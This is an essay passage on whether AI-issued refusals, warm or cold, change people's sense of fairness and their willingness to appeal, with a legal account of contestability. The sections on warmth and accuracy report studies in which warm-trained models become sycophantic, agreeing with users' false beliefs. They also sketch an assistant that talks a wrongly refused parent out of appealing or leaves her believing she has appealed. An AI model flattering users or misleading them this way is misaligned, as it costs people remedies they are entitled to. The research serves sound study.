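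Choi and Chao's figures support a weaker conclusion. They coded the three groups so that each is compared with the average of all three, not with another group. That is why the same coefficient, 0.01, appears when they compare the reminder group with the manager and with the plain AI. The coefficients imply that the AI scored about 0.29 points above the manager without the reminder and about 0.16 points above with it. The reminder therefore removed a little under half of the AI's advantage, but both the drop and the remaining advantage are small enough to be due to chance. Choi and Chao allow that people may place an AI with known biases somewhere between a human and an AI they have heard nothing bad about.

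### An acceptable decision is not a waived appeal

In an article for managers, Chao and Choi wrote that people who receive a negative decision from an AI are "far less inclined to question or appeal it". Their experiments did not measure this. The paper defines acceptance as taking an outcome without challenging it, but Choi and Chao asked participants how acceptable they found the decision. Participants had no appeal form, no deadline and nothing to gain by objecting.

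How people rate a decision can differ from what they do about it. The people in Lens's study who didn't appeal often knew that the agency was wrong, and they would probably have rated its decisions very unacceptable. Someone else might find a refusal fairly reasonable and still ask for a review because it takes only a phone call. Choi and Chao's question measures something close to acceptance and can't be used to detect acquiescence.

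The reported effect on acceptance is also indirect. People rated the AI as fairer, and people who gave higher fairness ratings found the decision more acceptable. Choi and Chao used these two links to calculate how much acceptance the AI gained from being seen as fairer. The calculation leaves out other reactions to an AI, such as annoyance at not dealing with a person, which could offset some of that gain.

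Two of the fairness scale's three items, lack of bias and impartiality, describe what people tend to expect of a machine. No item measured whether the decision maker had been respectful or had explained anything. "Fairer" in these experiments therefore mostly means "less likely to take sides", which is narrower than the four kinds of perceived fairness together.

### Real topics in 39 university courses

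A field experiment at a German university found no advantage for either the AI or the human. Esch and colleagues worked with lecturers in psychology, journalism, business and education who had to give each student a topic for a presentation or project. Students in all 39 courses entered their preferences in an online tool. In 20 courses, the lecturer announced that an AI would allocate the topics and that the lecturer would have no say. In the other 19, the lecturer claimed to be allocating them and took a two- or three-minute break to make that believable. The same fixed matching algorithm, which used no AI, allocated the topics in every course. The researchers randomly chose which explanation each course heard and which lecturers would tell students that the process was fair.

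Of the 614 students who took part, 329 remained in the analysis. Most of those excluded had already taken part in another course. Esch and colleagues had expected students to think better of the lecturer. On a scale from 1 to 5, perceived fairness averaged about 3.7 with the supposed AI and 3.8 with the lecturer. The researchers used Bayesian statistics, which can provide evidence for the absence of an effect as well as for its presence. Their data were about five times as likely if the decision maker made no difference to perceived fairness as if it did. The result was nearly the same for interpersonal fairness, where a human might be expected to do better.

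Choi and Chao's finding predicts that the AI should have compared better with a human decision maker among students who disliked their topics. Esch and colleagues tested for this pattern, and their data were about eleven times as likely without it as with it. Students who viewed their topic more favourably gave higher ratings of fairness, trust and satisfaction, and reported less outrage.

Telling students that the process was fair made no difference to perceived fairness either. Like an agency's assurance that it took great care, the statement gave them no fact to check. It may have narrowed the gap in trust between the lecturer and the AI, but the data were too weak to confirm or rule this out. Students who didn't hear the statement rated their trust in the lecturer at 4.13 and in the AI at 3.72, while those who heard it gave ratings of 4.02 and 3.98.

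The experiment improves on imagined disputes because the students had to live with their topics. But a dull seminar topic is a minor disappointment, and outrage averaged only about 2 out of 5. Esch and colleagues acknowledge that the decision maker might matter when outcomes are very poor. Students also rated the process and their outcome in the same survey, so those who liked the process may have viewed their topic more favorably. All students had stated their preferences beforehand, which gave them some voice whoever decided. The fair process effect suggests that this would make a disappointing topic easier to accept. The experiment also did not record how many students asked to change topics.

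### Strict chatbots, familiar teachers and judgemental callers

Research on customer service suggests a different reason why people might resent a machine's refusal less. CUHK Business School's *AI vs. humans* describes experiments by Shen, Xiong and Yu on chatbots that turn down requests. In one, 200 university students in south China received gift vouchers from a fictitious company and could ask a chatbot or a human representative for a different gift. All of them ended up with the default gift, but those who had dealt with the chatbot judged the service less harshly. Shen argues that people expect little flexibility from a chatbot, so they attribute its refusal to a rule rather than to unwillingness to help. For the same reason, they give a chatbot less credit when it grants a request.

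This explanation and Choi and Chao's have different implications for appeals. A parent who thinks an AI is impartial has a reason to think its refusal is correct. One who thinks it cannot make exceptions may still believe the refusal is wrong but see no point in arguing. If she did not appeal, that would not mean she agreed with the decision, even if she gave the agency a good satisfaction score. She might appeal if the letter told her that a person could change the result. The gift voucher experiment did not test this, because the students rated a service and had no later chance to take their request to somebody else.

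Teenagers reacted in the opposite way to an AI's decision. Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026), in *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, asked 250 seventh-grade students at a Chinese school to imagine getting 6 out of 10 for a set of maths exercises. The marker was either their regular maths teacher or an AI, and the researchers kept the tone of the texts neutral. On a seven-point scale, students' acceptance of the mark averaged 4.48 when it came from the teacher and 3.47 when it came from the AI. They also considered the teacher's mark fairer.

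Half of the classes also read the reason they had lost four points, which was that they had skipped steps in their working. The explanation raised the teacher's fairness rating from 3.17 to 3.99 out of 5, but the AI's only from 2.86 to 3.11. The gap between the two nearly tripled, whereas explanations had narrowed the gap between human and AI decisions in earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cited. They suggest that students see care in a teacher's reasons and mechanical rules in an AI's, even though both gave the same reason in the same words.

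The design has a serious weakness because Zhang and colleagues assigned one whole class to each of the four versions. If one class happened to like its maths teacher more than the others did, the difference would look exactly like an effect of the experiment. The sample of 250 students does not solve this problem, because there were in effect only four units to compare.

The research on debt collection also covers stigma, the feeling of being judged by the other party, which the other experiments leave out. Goetze and colleagues had 3,514 people, mostly in Europe, read the script of a phone call about an unpaid invoice, with either a human or an AI assistant on the line. Both calls ended with the same agreement to pay in instalments. Participants rated the human slightly fairer (an average of 4.33 versus 4.24 out of 5) and slightly more empathic, and they trusted the information equally in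 both calls. The largest difference was in stigma. According to the researchers' model, the probability of feeling stigmatised was 19% with the human and 11% with the AI, and the gap was wider among older participants.

The call with the human also had a longer wait and more pauses, so the label was not the only difference between the scripts. Participants did not need any experience of debt, and two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a debt collection company in Berlin. Still, the result on stigma is relevant to appeals, since some of Lens's welfare clients felt ashamed or avoided confronting their caseworkers. People in that position might find it easier to report an error to an AI than to an official who they think looks down on them. An AI decision maker could therefore encourage some challenges even as its impartial image discourages others. Goetze and colleagues did not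 test this, because the call in their script was a negotiation, with nothing to appeal.

### Why the results differ

Whether a decision is real or imagined may affect how people react, but this alone does not explain the differences between the studies. There is some evidence for an effect. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* reports that participants in an experiment by Chugunova and Luhan generally preferred an AI as decision maker, yet were happier with decisions made by people, however fair those decisions were. However, the clicking task and the gift vouchers were real, and the machine did better than the human in both. The maths mark was imaginary, and students preferred the teacher.

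Many researchers instead attribute these reactions to the task, arguing that people want humans for decisions that need judgement and are content with software for mechanical ones. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, found some support for this in an online experiment in which all 929 participants evaluated decisions by an AI. Their views depended partly on how much the task seemed to call for a human, although the strongest influence was again whether the outcome was good. But the distinction predicts the wrong result in two of the comparisons above. Marking maths exercises is among the most mechanical kinds of school assessment, yet the students still preferred their teacher. Settling a quarrel between colleagues takes judgement, but Choi and Chao's participants preferred the AI when they lost.

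Choi and Chao propose that people's reactions depend on whether they stand to gain or lose something. The applicants studied by Yalcin and colleagues hoped to gain a benefit or membership, while Choi and Chao's participants already belonged to an organisation and feared losing their standing in it. If the proposal is right, the parent whose new application was refused would care less about whether a person or an AI made the decision than a family whose food assistance was cut off. But Choi and Chao based this idea on a comparison of their results with earlier ones and did not test it. Choung, Seberger and David (2023) studied job applications, where people also stand to gain, and the title of their paper, *When AI is Perceived to Be Fairer than a Human*, fits the proposal poorly.

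Whether people have a reason to suspect the human of bias may better explain their reactions. A manager who settles a dispute between two employees might favour one of them, so employees may prefer an AI with no personal ties to either. Students rarely suspect a lecturer of deliberately giving them a dull topic, and most of them probably trust the maths teacher they see every week. Research cited by Esch and colleagues also suggests that people may find AI decisions fairer when their own social group has few members among the human decision makers. Choi and Chao cite a study in which people who expected discrimination preferred an algorithm, but no longer did so once they learned that it had been trained on human judgements. This explanation fits most of the results, but it remains a conjecture because no experiment described here varied suspicion of the human directly.

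If this is correct, AI would seem most impartial to people who have had bad experiences with officials. The woman in Suffolk County who expected hearing officers to side with caseworkers might well consider a computer's refusal more honest than a caseworker's. Researchers who recruit students and online survey takers will find few people like her, so they could underestimate how readily welfare clients would accept a refusal from an AI.

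Impartiality also would not protect the parent whose payslip was misread, because an AI can treat every applicant alike and still misread their payslips. Reminding her that AI may copy human prejudice would give her no reason to check her income figure. To have a reason, she would need to know that AI can misread documents, or to see the figure next to the one on her payslip.

In the clicking task, the AI seemed fairer partly because it seemed unemotional, so kind wording could make it seem less impartial. Choi and Chao suggest that people might judge a refusal more harshly if an AI delivered it with empathy. If so, a warm notice from an AI would make the parent more suspicious of the decision than a cold one would, while research on human officials would lead an agency to expect the opposite.

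## What a caring manner adds when an AI gives the decision

Testing whether kind wording makes an AI's refusal easier or harder to accept requires keeping the decision maker and the outcome the same and changing only the manner, as in the cold and warm notices. Few researchers have tried this. In most experiments on AI warmth, a chatbot consoles people, advises them or corrects their plans without deciding anything about them. These experiments can still show how people respond to kindness from software.

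### Why a machine's kindness may count for less

A caseworker who adds a kind sentence to a refusal spends a little time on it, so the parent can take it as a sign of goodwill. An AI can add the same sentence to every refusal with almost no effort. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* describes authenticity as the belief that someone genuinely invested time and emotional effort, and a reader who knows that software wrote the letter has little reason to believe that. Most readers will probably also assume that the software does not feel the regret it expresses. If Lind and Tyler are right that courtesy matters because it shows people their standing in a group, it should matter less coming from an AI, which has no standing in the parent's community.

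The argument about standing is weaker than it looks, though, because the agency does have standing in her community and chose the wording. In the warm notices, "our AI system" refuses the application but "we" are sorry, and a reader could take "we" to mean the staff. Experiments usually attribute the whole message to either a human or an AI, so they can't show how people read a letter that seems to have two authors.

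The best evidence that people discount kindness from a machine comes from *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described an emotional experience of their own and received a reply written by an AI. Some were told that the reply came from another participant, and others that it came from an AI. People found the same replies less empathic when they were labeled as coming from an AI.

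The discount varied with the kind of empathy. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* compared AI-written replies that stressed understanding a feeling, sharing it, or caring about the person. The label made almost no difference to ratings of the replies about understanding but lowered ratings of the other two kinds. If this carries over to the warm notices, "We know how much a family can depend on childcare" would keep most of its value, while "we are sorry" and "We wish you and your child well" would lose some.

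Rubin and colleagues found that participants who suspected an AI had helped with a reply supposedly from a person rated it as less empathic and supportive. If an agency's caseworkers let AI draft their letters, applicants might therefore start to doubt the caseworkers' kindness.

In these studies, the sender of the message had not just refused the participants anything. The studies also compare empathy from an AI with empathy from a human, so they show that the AI's is worth less but not whether it is better than none.

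There are signs that people can find an AI's words caring. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, reports that people rate AI's wording as more empathic than what humans write, but rate any text lower if they think an AI wrote it. *Do people want empathy from AI?* describes studies in which participants could choose the source. Most chose a human, but those who chose the AI found its reply more empathic and felt more heard. People who choose an AI may simply be those who like AI, and the parent with the childcare application cannot choose.

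*Why Consumers Prefer Chatbots' Simulated Empathy* (2026) reports a result that at first seems to contradict the discount. In four experiments, 1,435 people imagined good or bad events, for instance at work, in education or in a lottery, and told either a chatbot or a human about them. The listener then feigned empathy, responded neutrally or did not react. Participants preferred feigned empathy from the chatbot to feigned empathy from the human because they expected a chatbot to feel less, not because they considered it more honest.

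The two findings fit together if people like sincere human sympathy best, a chatbot's sympathy less, and insincere human sympathy least. Rubin and colleagues' participants had no particular reason to think that the supposed human was pretending. If this explanation is right, a stock phrase of regret might do less harm to an AI than to an official who obviously does not mean it. But the listeners in the four experiments only heard about the event, and people may respond less warmly to a chatbot that has just turned them down.

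*When customers know it's AI* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that situation, because its messages came from the side that had caused the problem. Participants judged replies to complaints about food delivery before and after learning whether an AI or a human had written them. They saw the AI as competent when the complaint was routine. When the complaint was emotionally charged, they found the AI's sympathy inauthentic once they knew its source, and those more familiar with such AI were more critical. Every reply expressed sympathy, so a plain reply from the AI might have done no better. The complaints were also about takeaway meals, which matter far less than a family's loss of its childcare subsidy.

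### Warm and plain versions of the same chatbot

In *The Impact of Empathy in Conversational AI*, Brunswicker, Rashidian and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth while keeping its reasoning the same. They had 277 people from a university participant pool in Chicago imagine being a tenant whose landlord had kept the deposit. Participants looked up their rights on a page of frequently asked questions or through one of two chatbots. One chatbot used neutral phrases such as "the landlord". The other used "your landlord" and "let us", thanked people for their answers and told them it cared about their experiences. Half of the participants read a version of the story meant to make them angry, in which the heating was broken during a Chicago winter.

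Among calm participants, trust averaged 15.6 with the neutral chatbot and 17.6 with the empathic one. Trust combined four questions on a seven-point scale, and the reported variances imply that this gap is about half a standard deviation, a medium effect. Among angry participants, average trust was slightly lower with the empathic chatbot (15.2) than with the neutral one (15.7). A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.54), so although Brunswicker and colleagues describe it as a reversal, it is safer to conclude that empathy did not raise trust among angry users. Average ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness were a little under one point higher with empathy in both moods. That is also not enough to rule out chance, though Brunswicker and colleagues conclude that empathy made the chatbot seem more helpful.

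These findings are also less certain because the paper's table and text don't match on which groups used the empathic chatbot and which read the angry story. This is probably a writing error, but if the groups were also mixed up in the data, the results would change.

A parent who has just lost a subsidy is likely to resemble the angry tenants more than the calm ones, so warm wording may do little for her trust. But the tenants were angry with a landlord, not with the chatbot, which was helping them draft a letter to him. Trusting it would support their challenge, whereas people who trust an AI that has just refused their application might be less likely to challenge the refusal.

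*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) reports an experiment in which politeness did calm people. The researchers asked 158 Americans to tell a chatbot about a plan that went against a recommendation, such as ordering fast food despite high blood pressure. A direct version of the chatbot gave orders like "You should not buy a new larger television." A polite version suggested an alternative, sometimes after saying that it respected the person's choice. A third version hesitated and corrected itself, as if its disapproval had slipped out.

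On a seven-point scale, anger averaged 1.73 with the polite chatbot and 2.45 with the direct one, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations. People also felt that the polite chatbot's message threatened their freedom less, by 0.77 standard deviations, and found the polite chatbot more persuasive (3.44 against 2.62). They described it as rather dull but reported giving its message about as much attention and thought as the direct chatbot's.

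These effects are larger than most in this field, but they probably come partly from content. "Have you considered a salad?" acknowledges that the user is free to ignore the advice, while "you should not" doesn't. A refused applicant isn't free to ignore the decision, so an agency can't soften its notice in the same way. It could truthfully tell her that she may challenge the decision, but that is a right and more than a warmth cue.

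The gain in persuasion could also do harm. Politeness made the chatbot's sensible advice more convincing, but it could do the same for a wrong income figure. However, Cox and colleagues cite an earlier study of people who refused a friend's request, in which softer words such as "could" and "may" made the refusal seem polite but did not necessarily stop the friend from asking again. This is one of the few findings on politeness and persistence after a refusal, though it concerns friends, who can ask again without much risk.

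*Empathic chatbots* (Juquelier, Poncin and Hazée, 2025) reports three experiments on customer service. Empathic chatbots made people feel more as if they were with someone and made the information seem better, and both effects raised satisfaction. Under time pressure, however, empathy could make the experience worse. The experiments did not measure whether people contested a decision. The effect on how people judged the information is more worrying here, because a parent who thinks better of the information in a warm letter might be slower to check it against her payslip. The time pressure result suggests putting the decision and the deadline before the sympathy, since someone may be reading the notice on her lunch break.

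### Giving reasons compared with sounding kind

An agency that wants people to see an AI's refusal as fair could also work on giving better reasons. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this with 4,250 people in Germany. Each participant read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move nearer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place close to home, and a student who had applied for a master's programme. They then read the authority's decision, which either carried an official's signature or stated that it was fully automated.

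The letters differed in the reasons they gave. The daycare letter shows how:

- One version gave the refusal alone.
- Another added only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations.
- A third stated the general rule, which was to offer care close to home as far as the chosen centres had room.
- A causal version added that the centres the mother had named were full.
- A counterfactual version added that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

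Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. When no reasons were given, automated decisions scored 0.58 points below human ones. The causal reason raised scores by 1.22 points for automated decisions and 0.82 for human ones, so the gap shrank to about 0.17. The counterfactual reason did almost as well. In the daycare case, where the mother's request most resembled the childcare application, a visible gap remained even with individual reasons.

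Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in their maths classes, where an explanation helped the teacher more than the AI. Henning and Langenbach's result deserves more weight because they compared hundreds of people in each condition rather than one school class. The settings also differ, since students know their teacher but few applicants know the official who signs a letter.

The reference to "applicable regulations" also raised fairness ratings, by 0.30 points for automated decisions and 0.39 for human ones, although it gave the applicant no information. Some of the benefit of reasons therefore comes from simply including something that looks like a reason, and a kind sentence may work in a similar way. But for automated decisions, the individual reason raised fairness ratings about four times as much as the reference to regulations, so content clearly mattered.

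This does not settle whether reasons matter more than tone, because Henning and Langenbach did not vary tone. Greenberg's smoking-ban study varied both and found that each helped, but its speakers were human. In research on recruiting, Ochmann, Michels and colleagues (2024) studied transparency together with anthropomorphism, which means humanlike features in software. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, cite that study among work on why a system may seem unfair even though it meets technical standards of fairness. However, humanlike features such as a name and a face do not necessarily make a hiring program warm.

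Lindermayr and colleagues also suggest when tone might outweigh reasons, drawing on a theory that people with enough time and motivation weigh the information itself, while others rely on superficial cues and rules of thumb. A tired parent, for example, might go by the friendly tone instead of comparing the income figure with her payslip. This is only a proposal, and Juquelier and colleagues' finding complicates it, because the customers whom empathy could put off were the hurried ones.

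Participants in the German experiment judged other people's cases and could not check whether a reason was true, so a false reason would presumably have raised their ratings just as much. In the misread payslip case, the individual reason "Your monthly income is $5,920" may likewise make the wrong refusal seem fairer. But unlike "we are sorry", it also gives the parent a number she can compare with her own documents. Reasons can therefore make people both more willing to accept a decision and better able to challenge it.

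### What happens to accuracy when a model becomes warmer

All four notices contain the same facts because a person wrote them that way. An agency that lets a language model talk to applicants cannot assume the facts will stay the same, since a model trained to sound warmer may also give different answers.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations with the AI's replies rewritten in a warmer style. They tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. When the user stated a false belief, the warm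 models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter the user sycophancy.

To check that training in general was not the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same conversations in a cold style and trained three of the models on them. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. An agency would be more likely to put "be warm" in the model's instructions than to retrain it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, tested such instructions. With two of the models, the instructions had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect, although errors still rose by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

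Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth makes models less accurate. They trained three small models on similar conversations, once with warm replies and once with the original replies. Both kinds of training made the models perform worse. The Llama model's score on a test of common falsehoods fell from 0.74 to 0.65 either way. They attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between chatty training conversations and factual test questions, and most of it disappeared when they used training material closer to the tests.

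The models still lost honesty after training on the better-matched material with uniformly warm replies. The three models' scores fell by 0.23, 0.09 and 0.13 on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the belief it otherwise states. A second set of models learned from the same questions, but with a tone suited to each subject, such as firm for false beliefs and professional for medicine. Two of these lost less honesty (0.08 and 0.06) and the third gained 0.20. Because the questions were the same, the difference probably comes from how the replies were written. Shi and colleagues make a good case that warmth does not damage a model's general knowledge, but their figures suggest that a model trained to be warm about everything is more likely to give way under pressure.

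Both teams used models that are now old or small. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for a preferred answer. With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios designed to test for it. Everyday rates are probably lower, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, kept the version it failed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was also one of the eight models tested, so this selection may have raised its rate in particular.

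Instructions to put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy but made the models colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7%, but it failed to respond properly to the user's feelings in 42% of the scenarios designed to test that, up from 6%. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the same model to be both firm and proportionately warm, it was sycophantic in 25% of scenarios and almost never cold. They tuned these instructions to their own scoring rules, so the result shows what is possible more than what an agency should expect. Still, it suggests that a model can be considerate without giving in when instructed to do both.

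No model in these tests had to estimate someone's chances on appeal, but the results suggest how one could get them wrong. Suppose the parent writes to the agency's assistant, "I suppose I just earn too much. Is there any point in appealing?" A sycophantic model would kindly agree with her, and she would drop a case that she should win, leaving the error uncorrected. An applicant who is angry and certain of success might get encouragement for a hopeless case, which would waste only some of his time and a reviewer's. Lens's non-appealers in Suffolk County already expected to lose, so a friendly assistant that agreed with them would confirm the belief that held them back. If they also mentioned being sad, as people who have lost benefits might, the older warm models would have been least reliable.

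The same benchmark also produced a more hopeful result. Pulipaka and colleagues included scenarios in which the user presented real evidence that should change the model's answer, and every model took it into account every time. A parent who typed in both figures from her payslip would therefore have a good chance of a correct answer, but if she only sounded resigned, she would depend on the model to ask for them.

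### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the warmth of an AI's refusal and measured how many people appealed or said they would. The four notices could be used in such an experiment.

Researchers could recruit people online and offer a $10 bonus to anyone whose invented payslip shows an income below a limit. An AI reads the payslip and refuses the bonus. The refusal is correct for half of the participants, but for the other half the AI has mistaken the year-to-date figure for monthly pay. Each person receives one of the four notices at random, which makes eight groups. The appeal form takes ten minutes to fill in, so that appealing requires some effort, and a human reviewer pays anyone who appeals and was wrongly refused. The researchers record who appeals before the deadline and ask everyone afterwards how fair the decision was and whether they noticed a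 mistake. At the end, they pay everyone the AI wrongly refused.

The comparison needs correct refusals as well as wrong ones. Suppose that with the cold open notice, 20% of the correctly refused and 60% of the wrongly refused appeal. If the warm open notice lowers the rate among the correctly refused to 10% and doesn't change the other, it has spared people pointless appeals, but if it lowers the rate among the wrongly refused to 40%, it has left more errors uncorrected. It could also raise the rate among the correctly refused to 30% and lower the rate among the wrongly refused to 50%. With equal numbers in both groups, the overall appeal rate would then be 40% under either notice, and an agency that looked only at that rate would conclude that the wording made no difference.

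Comparing open and closed notices would show whether a usable appeal route protects people from any such effect. If warmth suppresses appeals only when people have to find the route themselves, an agency could keep its kind wording as long as it added the route. Other notices could replace "our AI system" with "a caseworker" to test whether people react differently to the same warmth from a human. If Choi and Chao are right to suspect that empathy makes an AI's refusal seem harsher, the warm notice should lead to more appeals when the AI decides, but not when the caseworker does.

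Such an experiment would be feasible. Researchers would need about 200 people in each of the eight groups, or 1,600 in total, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10%. Choi and Chao recruited more than that for their six experiments. The weakness would be the low stakes, since nobody feels ashamed of asking for a $10 bonus or fears that a caseworker will take revenge.

A trial with real applicants would include the shame and the fear. To avoid knowingly sending wrong refusals, which would be unethical, an agency could randomly vary the wording of the refusals it sends anyway, have independent staff re-examine them whether or not the applicant appealed, and correct any mistakes. The trial would have to be much larger, though, because few people appeal in practice. At the 3.5% appeal rate that Lens found in New York State outside the city, detecting a one-fifth drop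 in that rate would take nearly 10,000 refusals with warm wording and as many with cold. Detecting the same drop among wrong refusals alone would take more than twice as many refusals overall, even if 44% of them were wrong, as in the estimate for food assistance.

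## What makes a decision open to challenge

Appealing would be simple in the proposed $10 experiment, but real agencies, universities and employers can make it impossible in practice. When they do, the parent cannot get the refusal changed, whether the letter is kind or cold and however she feels about it.

### Six links in a chain

Contestability works like a chain with six links, and a decision subject needs every one of them to hold:

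- Notice: the parent learns that the agency has refused her.
- Reasons: she learns why, and which information about her the agency used.
- Grounds: the rules treat her objection as a reason to change the decision.
- Route: she can find out where to object and do it before the deadline.
- Reviewer: somebody looks at the case again and has the power to change the result.
- Remedy: the correction reaches her before the harm is done.

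In *Designing for Contestation*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019) drew a similar list from Australian administrative law, the rules for challenging government decisions there. They compiled it informally from the lead author's legal training and government work, and offer it as a draft for designers to add to.

Losses along the chain multiply. Suppose nine in ten of the wrongly refused people who reach each of the six links get past it. About 53 in 100 (0.9⁶) would then end up with a remedy. If only two in ten found the route in time and the other links stayed the same, about 12 in 100 would get a remedy, and flawless reviewers would raise that only to 13. An agency with such reviewers could truthfully report that they correct every mistake brought to them, even though 87 of every 100 mistakes would stand.

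People may lose the chance to challenge a decision if they don't know how to appeal. Lyons and colleagues describe Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users. When a platform removed their content, 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some of those who did not appeal did not know how, and others expected no reply. Users also complained that a platform had told them they could appeal but had not explained how.

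### Where the four notices fail

All four notices supply the first link. They also give reasons, but these are less complete than they seem. In Australia, a person who requests a statement of reasons should also get the evidence behind each finding, but none of the notices shows where the $5,920 came from. The parent has to work out for herself that it is the year-to-date figure on her February payslip. The open notices at least point her to the right document by mentioning that a caseworker will check "your payslip".

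Her grounds for challenging the refusal are the same whichever notice she gets, because they come from the subsidy rules. She earns less than the limit, so the refusal is based on a mistake of fact.

The warm closed notice has an acceptable tone but doesn't explain how to challenge the decision, so the parent has to find the office and the deadline herself. She also can't tell from it whether a person would look at her payslip again or the same software would reread it. Lyons and colleagues ask whether an algorithmic review would simply produce the same decision. The open notices explain how to challenge the decision and who would review it.

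None of the notices, not even the warm open one, covers the remedy. The parent doesn't learn how long the recheck will take or whether the agency will pay for the weeks in between. If it takes two months, she may lose the childcare place or her job before a caseworker agrees with her. "We will decide within ten working days and backdate any payment to the day you applied" would help her more than the good wishes, if the agency kept to it.

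### Explanations, oversight and complaints lines

Institutions can offer several things that resemble contestability without changing the decision. An explanation comes closest, since people can rarely object to a decision they don't understand. But participants in Henning and Langenbach's experiment rated refusals as fairer when they came with reasons, even though they couldn't act on those reasons. Lyons and colleagues cite Vaccaro and Karahalios, who studied appeals in courts, credit scoring and insurance and concluded that people need both to understand the decision and to have a system that supports appeals.

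The explanation also doesn't have to cover how the model works, for example how the software recognises digits. The parent needs the figure, its source and the limit, and an explanation that would satisfy a computer scientist might leave out all three.

In human oversight, an institution's own staff check the AI's output, usually before the decision goes out, as the Nevada referee does when signing the AI's ruling. An official who approves the decision to refuse the parent sees $5,920 on a screen, and perhaps the payslip if there is time, but the parent already knows she doesn't earn that much. If the parent starts a review, she brings this knowledge to it, which oversight leaves out.

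A complaints line deals with how staff behave. *Fair Hearings*, the Community Service Society of New York's guide for people who help benefit claimants, distinguishes three procedures. A claimant can request a hearing about the decision, ask for a conference (an informal meeting with an employee who has the authority to decide), or file a grievance with another office if a worker has mistreated or misinformed her or refused to follow the law. A successful grievance might bring her an apology but no money. An AI that was always courteous would give her little reason to file a grievance about how it treated her, so an agency could see complaints about staff fall while its decisions got no better.

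The guide advises advocates to request the formal hearing even while they try to settle the matter informally, because they might otherwise miss the deadline and the client could lose the right to keep receiving benefits until the hearing. A friendly assistant poses the same risk. If the parent tells it about the mistake and it thanks her and promises to pass her concern on, she may reasonably believe she has appealed. Unless the agency counts that conversation as a challenge, her 30-day deadline still applies.

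### One refusal, the rule behind it, or the AI

A parent who wins her review gets the subsidy, but the software keeps reading payslips the same way. If it confuses the two figures because of how her employer lays out its payslips, her colleagues will get the same refusal. Lyons and colleagues point out that appeals may never reveal such a fault, and they suggest outside audits to find it. In Australia, an ombudsman can also investigate patterns that no single applicant could see. Appeals may still be an agency's first sign of trouble, so wording that discouraged wrongly refused people from appealing could leave the fault in place for everyone else.

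The parent might instead think that $4,200 is too low a limit for a family of two. A caseworker can't fix that by rechecking her payslip. Australian law separates merits review from judicial review. In merits review, the reviewer considers whether the decision was right on the facts, the law and the policy, and can replace it. In judicial review, a judge considers only whether the agency acted lawfully, and can order it to decide again. Neither reviewer will raise the limit because a family thinks it is too low, unless the limit itself is unlawful.

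Another person may accept the limit and the figures but object to an AI deciding at all. A human reviewer gives this person part of what they want, but only after the AI has decided and only if they ask. The open notices let the parent challenge "this decision", which covers a misread payslip but not the limit or the software. Even people who can see the software's faults may struggle to prove them. Lyons and colleagues mention teachers in Houston who lost their jobs over scores they could not check because a company kept its method secret.

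### Hearings before the money stops

American constitutional law has an unusually strong rule about when a remedy must be available. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged how officials ended their welfare payments. The city sent recipients a letter with its reasons at least seven days ahead. They could reply in writing to a higher official but could not appear before that official, and they could get a proper hearing only after the payments had stopped.

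The court held that this violated the constitutional guarantee of due process. Before stopping someone's welfare, an agency must give timely notice with detailed reasons and let the recipient speak to the decision maker, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. The decision maker must be impartial, must not have taken part in the decision under review, and should state the reasons and evidence for the ruling.

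The judges reasoned that people with no income must spend their time finding the means to live, which leaves them less able to fight the agency. They rejected written statements as a substitute for a hearing because most recipients lacked the education to write persuasively and could not get professional help. They also quoted a law review article's claim that an appeal takes "a degree of security, awareness, tenacity, and ability which few dependent people have."

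The officials had argued that cutting payments before a hearing saved money, partly because most people accepted a termination without challenge. By that reasoning, a low appeal rate saves money whether people were satisfied or had given up. The officials also conceded in court that they did not meet their own deadlines of ten working days to hold a hearing and twelve more to decide, so a notice can describe an appeal process that is mostly unavailable in practice.

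*Goldberg* has limits. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the same court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the burden of more procedure, and allowed officials to stop disability benefits before a hearing. *Goldberg* also protects people who already receive a benefit that the law guarantees to everyone who qualifies, whereas the parent is a new applicant. A childcare programme that can turn eligible families away when its budget runs out may guarantee nothing. Other rules fill part of this gap. New York also allows appeals against refused applications, and federal food assistance rules require a refusal notice to explain the right to a hearing, so an agency could not lawfully send either closed notice to someone it had refused food assistance.

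Justice Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, predicted that agencies would respond to the ruling by investigating applicants longer before paying them anything. Some states now use AI to scan food assistance applications before benefits go out, which is the stage where *Goldberg* helps applicants least.

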